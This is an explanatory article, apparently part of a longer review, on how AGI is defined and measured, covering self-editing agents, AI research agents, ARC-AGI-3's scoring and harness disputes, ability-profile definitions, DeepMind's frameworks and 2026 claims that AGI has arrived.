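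A head start may also matter less over time. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents edit themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting from an existing grader that worked, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601. People still set the tasks and the rules for selecting agents, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that improvement speeds itself up.

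### AI research as a test

An AI system that could do AI research might improve the models themselves, as well as the harness around them. Anthropic reports that its models made AI training code run about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

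The speed-up is easier to check than the index, but it measures a narrower skill. The model is told what to improve and can measure each attempt, so it doesn't have to choose a question worth studying. Faster code also speeds up only part of the work. If running the code takes half of a project's time, making the code 52 times faster makes the whole project just under twice as fast.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the less structured part of research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2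 and the other a 1.

Many of the failures were at the meta-level. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then tried no others, although it had 110 hours left. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

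The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers, including one that the agents ran themselves, found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. However, we can't tell how good the agents' own reviewer was. It never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, and it might have rejected good ones too.

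Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, using logs from trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they say this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Still, the team's results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can get much better at speeding up code without getting better at noticing that a project has failed.

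### A separate ability, or ordinary problem-solving?

One view is that the meta-level is ordinary problem-solving applied to oneself. Thinking is treated as an action, and the value of a computation is its expected value, calculated as for any other action. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the same idea, since editing its own code is a programming task and a better programmer should be better at it. The hyperagents' most useful practices were keeping records and notes, which would help with almost any project. Wang goes further and regards intelligence itself as a meta-capability, which would make all of intelligence meta-level.

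The case for treating meta-level skill as a separate ability is that task skill often occurs without it. The research agents were good at engineering but managed their time poorly. Models can answer a question correctly without being able to predict that they will. The agent that was useful for building a mathematics grader was the one that made changes, not the one that had become good at other tasks.

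But someone can be good at one skill and bad at another even if the two don't depend on separate abilities. A good chess player may be a bad cook simply because she has never cooked. Models may likewise be poor at judging themselves because they have had little experience of it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that their agents misjudged time because the agents learned from the writing of people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If so, learning from records of their own work should help. Yax and Oudeyer tried something similar when they trained models to predict their own accuracy, but it worked only on questions close to the training data. This suggests that more experience alone may not be enough, although the evidence is inconclusive because it covers only ten models and one kind of question.

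A more direct test, based on psychologists' reasoning about g, would be to measure all four meta-level abilities in many systems with equal task skill. If systems that divide their time well also tend to know their limits, learn faster with practice and make better changes to their own code, that would be evidence of a common ability. If the four scores were unrelated, "meta-level" would just be a label for four different skills.

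## How ARC-AGI-3 turns a definition into a test

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that come without instructions. It tests whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, released it in March 2026. It is meant to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize would call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

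Two earlier tests in the series used puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize kept the test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones and train it on the solutions. In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, the model correctly matched the numbers in a grid to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned colours or the name of the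 test.

### Learning a game from scratch

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols.

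Nobody tells the player the goal. The player has to explore to find out what the actions do, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist and can collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

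The designers also checked whether the games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. For example, if each game alone takes a 400-line program, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer suggests that learning one game teaches most of the other. This is a rough, practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring shared knowledge by program length.

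ARC Prize also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. Solving a level that meets this target takes at least 13 bits of optimization power. The standard was looser for first levels, and a random player wins the first level of one game once in 355 tries.

### Trying the games on people

ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and each person had only one attempt. ARC Prize considered a game for the final set only if at least two people had completed every level.

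This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the 25 public games, all ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished the game they were playing in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The other 110 games are private. ARC Prize uses 55 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. It reserves the remaining 55 for a prize competition.

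### From moves to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it for each level that the AI completes as

level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An action is any move or other input that affects the state of the game. Any reasoning or tool use the AI does between moves doesn't count. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first attempt at the game. If the number of those people is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values, so with four people it is the third-lowest.

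Suppose the baseline is 20 actions:

| AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 (4.00 without the maximum) |
| 19 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

If a person needs 20 actions and an AI takes 40, the AI would score 0.5 without squaring. ARC Prize thought this too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, so it squares the ratio, which lowers the score to 0.25. The formula in the technical report also squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's text gives the maximum score as 1.15.

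To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, which is 100 here. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a slower success would have earned less than 0.04 on that level. But a player has to finish each level to reach the next. An agent that took 110 actions to finish the first of five levels, and then matched the baseline on the rest, would score 94% if allowed to continue and zero if stopped.

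Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, which total 15. The score for the game is the weighted average of its level scores, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The total score is the average over all games, so a score of 25% doesn't mean the AI finished a quarter of them.

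### The revision of April 2026

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and the maximum score was 1. ARC Prize changed both in April, after people and programs had submitted nearly a million results on the public games.

The old baseline depended too much on luck. In at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and a player who chose wrongly was compared with someone who had happened to choose well. Suppose ten people complete a level, the second-best takes 12 actions, and the sixth-best takes 20. An AI that takes 24 actions scores 25% against the old baseline of 12 and 69% against the new baseline of 20. But the change makes no difference on a level that only two or three people completed, because the second-best result is still the baseline. Luck can still affect the hardest levels, which also have the greatest weight.

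The higher maximum lets a player make up for one weak level. Suppose someone easily beats the baseline on the first four of five levels but takes 22 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20. Under the old maximum they would score 94%, despite playing better than the typical person overall. The extra credit from the first four levels now raises their score to 100%.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

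The best scores on the semi-private games rose slowly at first and then very fast:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April, after the revision | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By the end of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
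| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Newer models didn't always do better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scores in the table are also not strictly comparable. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to keep notes, but didn't retest six earlier models because of the cost, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither change could explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

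ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports instead that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that needs about half the baseline number of actions easily reaches the maximum score, so the test can no longer measure how far it exceeds the baseline.

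Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which control moved which part, and what it planned to do next. In one note, it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player wasn't carrying anything.

### Two harnesses and two scores

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around the model. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep visible notes from one turn to the next, but it has to choose what to record. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarise the earlier part of a long game (compaction).

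ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
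| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. She also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol was tested on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

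Small differences in the table may not mean much, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance might also explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Or a model with its reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Using more reasoning often reduced the cost, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. The highest score on the Provider Adapter cost $342 per game, and the highest on the Standard harness cost $475. A human participant cost about $12.78 per game attempted. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did with the public games, the cost is about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus. ARC Prize notes that most of this money pays for people's time. It estimates that the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth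 of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

OpenAI had raised the issue of memory before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. It could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 pictures would fit, while a game can last hundreds of turns.

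When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these settings are the fair ones because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. It also estimates, from ARC Prize's records, that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

News reports compare Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. It is also unclear which set is harder. The technical report describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report better.

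ARC Prize had good reason to keep harnesses out of its official scores at launch, because a harness can contain the answers. To show this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Less extreme harnesses can also contain much of their designers' intelligence. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't help with unfamiliar games, and that a future AGI shouldn't need them.

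Chollet later distinguished between two kinds of harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects any that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he can accept this if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. Since September the foundation has reported both kinds of score, though it still believes an AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

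Critics of the 99.9% score object that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is a problem for ranking companies, because each model would use different software, but much less of a problem for measuring how efficiently Astra learns. Preserving the model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the people who set the baseline also remembered what they were thinking on the previous turn. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move and had only their notes would probably need more moves too. The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing a model with people, and the Standard harness for comparing models with each other.

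Other harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95% with Sol. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, and when a game went badly, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. But Schema gives the model a general method rather than the answers, since writing down the rules and testing them is useful in almost any unfamiliar game.

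Astra came up with a similar method itself in a separate test, where ARC Prize let it run its own code. It wrote maze solvers, models of the moving patrols, and a program that compared its predictions with what it saw. When a harness supplies such a method, the model deserves only part of the credit. ARC Prize had predicted in April that developers would build the best ideas from harnesses into their models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. A score from the same model could therefore count as assisted one year and unassisted the next, depending on whether the developer put the software in a harness or in the model.

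### What counting actions leaves out

ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a single measure of several resources, including data, time and computing power. It measures data best, because each action shows the player something new about the game, but it measures computing power badly, because a model can try out thousands of moves in its reasoning without lowering its score. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by reporting the cost of each run next to the score.

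Not counting thought may also favor the models in the comparison with people. Participants had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for solving it, regardless of how many moves they used. If they weren't sure what a key did, pressing it was quicker than thinking about it. A model that reasons at length before every action will often need fewer experiments. Some of Astra's 51.7% advantage may therefore exist because people used extra moves to save time, not because they had more difficulty learning.

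A larger gap between the test and the definition is that nobody measures a model's prior knowledge. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience gained during play. The designers try to make priors equal by using games that require only basic knowledge and keeping the test games private. That prevents a model from memorising the games, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar ones. The model would then resemble the card player who already knew similar games. The technical report classifies such training as overfitting and says the official scores should discount it as far as possible, but a tester who can only exchange moves with a model can't see how its developer trained it.

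This may have mattered for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the games' format became public, unlike earlier models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

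ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the test about once a year, and watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. The comparison could reveal that a model had seen particular private games, but it is less likely to detect general practice with this kind of game, which could raise both scores. Games from outside the series, like Ning's, are a better check for such practice, as long as their designers keep them private.

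## What the competing definitions say about current AI systems

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games, but a system could excel at this and still forget every game by the next day. The main alternative to a single test or formula is a profile, which lists the abilities people use and scores each one separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes such a profile and defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult.

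Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over many decades by studying which test results tend to go together in people. Almost all the major IQ tests now draw on it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points out of 100, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
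|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
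| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the shape that matches another after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

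GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the second result to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction.

The total also depends on how the points are divided within each ability. Working out a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong" is the part closest to ARC-AGI-3's games. It is worth only 1 point out of 100, while Chollet would give it most of the points. A model could therefore go from failing such games to mastering them with little change in its total.

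Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two graders may reach different totals. It is also unclear what an ordinary adult would score. The maximum score represents someone who has mastered every area, and they say a college degree isn't enough to reach it. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that it has 57% of a typical graduate's ability. The paper also doesn't show how the models of 2026 would score, since it covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

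### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average is 90, which looks close to general intelligence. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of 1/score, punishes weak spots even more severely:

| Tenth score, if the other nine are 100 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
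|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average overstates progress, because it lets great strength in one ability hide a complete lack of another. All three means belong to one family:

mean with exponent p = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1, the harmonic mean when p = −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. These results are based on an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58.

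A single zero would reduce the score to zero across half of this range, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of that number has a large effect. If it is a millionth of the maximum, which roughly reproduces Fourati's published figures, the geometric mean of GPT-5's scores in the table above is 15. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 on memory storage, the mean would be 39. But Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so each ability's score moves in steps of 10 on a scale of 100. Much of the coherence score therefore depends on the difference between 0 and 1, which their scoring can't detect.

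Fourati supports the measure by noting that its scores are close to some benchmark results. GPT-5 scores 24 on the measure, and a stronger version, GPT-5 Pro, scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 scores 7, and it scored 6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because the tests have no common unit, and easier questions would have produced different percentages.

The right way to combine the scores depends on the tasks. If each task needs only one ability, and all ten abilities come up equally often, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero will do 90% of the tasks, as the ordinary average suggests, but it will do none if every task needs all ten. Most jobs are somewhere in between, and a weakness in memory matters much more to a project manager than to a translator of short letters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole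 profile of scores.

### DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks for measuring progress towards AGI. The earlier one, Levels of AGI (2023), classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A system can reach a level in a narrow field or in general, and autonomy is rated on a separate scale. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. The next level, Competent AGI, is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

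The levels didn't come with a set of tests. DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes what such tests would have to cover. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and the executive functions that control behaviour, such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the framework treats metacognition as a separate faculty. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, but proposes reporting it separately.

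In their procedure, testers first give the system private tasks for each faculty, which an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what share of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a sample of people, a comparison missing from Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but most people aren't above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The true share is higher because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it can't be more than half. A system could therefore fall short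 of this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure only with imaginary systems. They say there are large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers can't yet use the framework to assess a real system.

They also want to test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work or how to separate them. They acknowledge the awkward implication that a better harness makes a model more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a huge context to make up for a model's lack of lasting memory, or a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall. They argue that a long context takes a lot of computation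 and won't be enough for tasks that take weeks. Whether a model with saved notes has long-term memory thus depends on the tester's framework, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness.

### Whether human tests stay valid for machines

A test can be reliable without measuring what it is supposed to. If a tester reads a person a story and asks about it an hour later, the person has to answer from memory. A language model that still has the full text in its context only has to reread it, so the same questions test reading instead. The tester can start a new conversation before asking, but then the result depends on whether the developer has added a way for the model to save notes.

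Discussing Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Aguilera Briones argues that a century of testing people has shown how to get consistent results from them, but not that the tests measure the same property in machines, or that a score means the same thing for two different kinds of system. On a speed test, for example, a model may reply slowly because a data centre is busy.

The tests still show whether a machine can do the tasks in them, but predicting how it will do on other tasks requires separate evidence. In people, a poor memory for stories and addresses predicts trouble in daily life. To find out whether this holds for AI systems, researchers could measure memory storage in many systems and see whether the low scorers do worse on projects that last several days. Until someone does this, a profile is better used as a list of strengths and gaps than as a forecast of what a system can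 do at work.

Aguilera Briones also grades five kinds of definition on how well they would work as a public standard for deciding whether AGI has arrived:

| What counts as general intelligence | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at tasks | partly | low | low | low | low |
| Replacing human workers | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
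| Reaching a level (DeepMind, 2023) | partly | high | high | partly | partly |
| Matching a human profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partly | high | partly |
| Learning efficiently (Chollet) | high | high | partly | high | partly |

One person assigned the grades and no second grader has checked them, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. The grades also can't show which definition to use. The last two rows are identical, but a system that learns games quickly and forgets them overnight would do well on one definition and badly on the other.

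The paper then tests the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The first kind of definition supports the claim, but the levels, the profile and the learning tests don't, and there was too little evidence to say whether the systems could replace workers. Part of this verdict is out of date because it relies on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on that test by July 2026.

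### Six measurements of one system

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with results on many benchmarks. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Astra's score in very hard mathematics, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives its scores in office work. The table lists these scores alongside the measures from earlier sections. "Not measured" means no work discussed here gives a figure for Astra.

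| Part of intelligence | Measure | Value for Astra | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on hard tasks | FrontierMath Tier 4, reported by OpenAI | 98% | September 2026 |
| | Optimization power, in bits | not measured | |
| Breadth | Profile of ten human abilities | not measured | |
| | Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks | 59.3% | September 2026 |
| Cost | Price per ARC-AGI-3 game, for the best run on each harness | $342 (Provider Adapter) or $475 (Standard) | 3 September 2026 |
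| | Search efficiency (K) | not measured | |
| Learning in new environments | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) or 62.7% (Standard) | 3 September 2026 |
| Task length | METR's 50% time horizon | not measured | |
| Control of its own methods | Calibration and sensitivity of its confidence | not measured | |

Astra solves nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that almost no one could solve, but fails about two in five office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, it scores 41.4%. These results don't show that Astra is worse than people at office work, because people might also fail many of these tasks, and Business Standard gives no human scores.

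On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times are how long the models worked, whereas a time horizon, one of the missing values, is based on how long a skilled person would need. Astra may have a very long time horizon, but the 40 minutes are not evidence for or against that.

The evidence about Astra's control of its own methods is similarly incomplete. The notation and the prediction-checking program it devised for the ARC-AGI-3 games show meta-level skill, but ARC Prize presents them as examples and doesn't score them. The examples don't show whether Astra knows when it is likely to be wrong.

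### Telling factual disputes from disputes about definitions

One way to sort the disagreements about Astra is to ask whether they would end if both sides saw its results on every possible test. Those that would end are about facts, and the rest are about which results matter.

The dispute over the 62.7% and 99.9% scores would continue, because both sides accept the scores and disagree only about whether a model's preserved reasoning is part of the system being tested. The dispute over whether excellent mathematics can make up for a poor memory would also continue.

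Other disputes would end if the results were available. People don't need to agree on a definition of intelligence to find out whether Astra can follow an instruction that a user gave it a month ago, or how often it fails when someone slightly changes a task it usually completes. These questions are the easiest to settle.

A third group of disputes involves both. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". Before collecting the facts, anyone applying this definition has to decide whether it includes physical work, how to count jobs that the technology itself creates, and how much human supervision a highly autonomous system can have. Two economists who decide these questions differently could reach different answers from the same data.

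### Those who say general intelligence is here

The most detailed case that large language models already have general intelligence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that they do "by reasonable standards".

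Chen and three colleagues, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, argue that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like way of thinking or more than human ability, because no individual person meets those conditions. They also don't require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose illness left him almost unable to move or speak. They answer critics who point out that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories too.

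Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. The second tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we would not require more of a person to consider them generally intelligent.

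Their argument works well against definitions that most people would fail. It also works against treating the score of zero for memory storage as decisive. Someone who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury may still reason and converse well, and we wouldn't normally say they had lost their general intelligence.

The argument is weakest where it infers intelligence from olympiad medals. As with Chollet's example of chess programs, a medal doesn't show an ability to learn if the system's developers can supply as much training as they like. So the case is convincing if intelligence means skill across many fields, but incomplete if it means learning efficiently. Astra's results on unfamiliar games have since provided some of the missing evidence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because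 a reader may accept that a system has general intelligence by ordinary human standards, yet use "AGI" for something much more demanding.

Claims from the industry are harder to test because they often come without a definition. When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that AGI had arrived, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He added that the term no longer had any contractual effect, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. The two companies had reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being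 generally intelligent.

If we use the Charter's definition instead, the published results don't establish Brockman's claim. They show that Astra needs less supervision than earlier models, but not that it outperforms people at most paid work.

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived, and Expansión notes that he didn't define it. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had defined AGI modestly, as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

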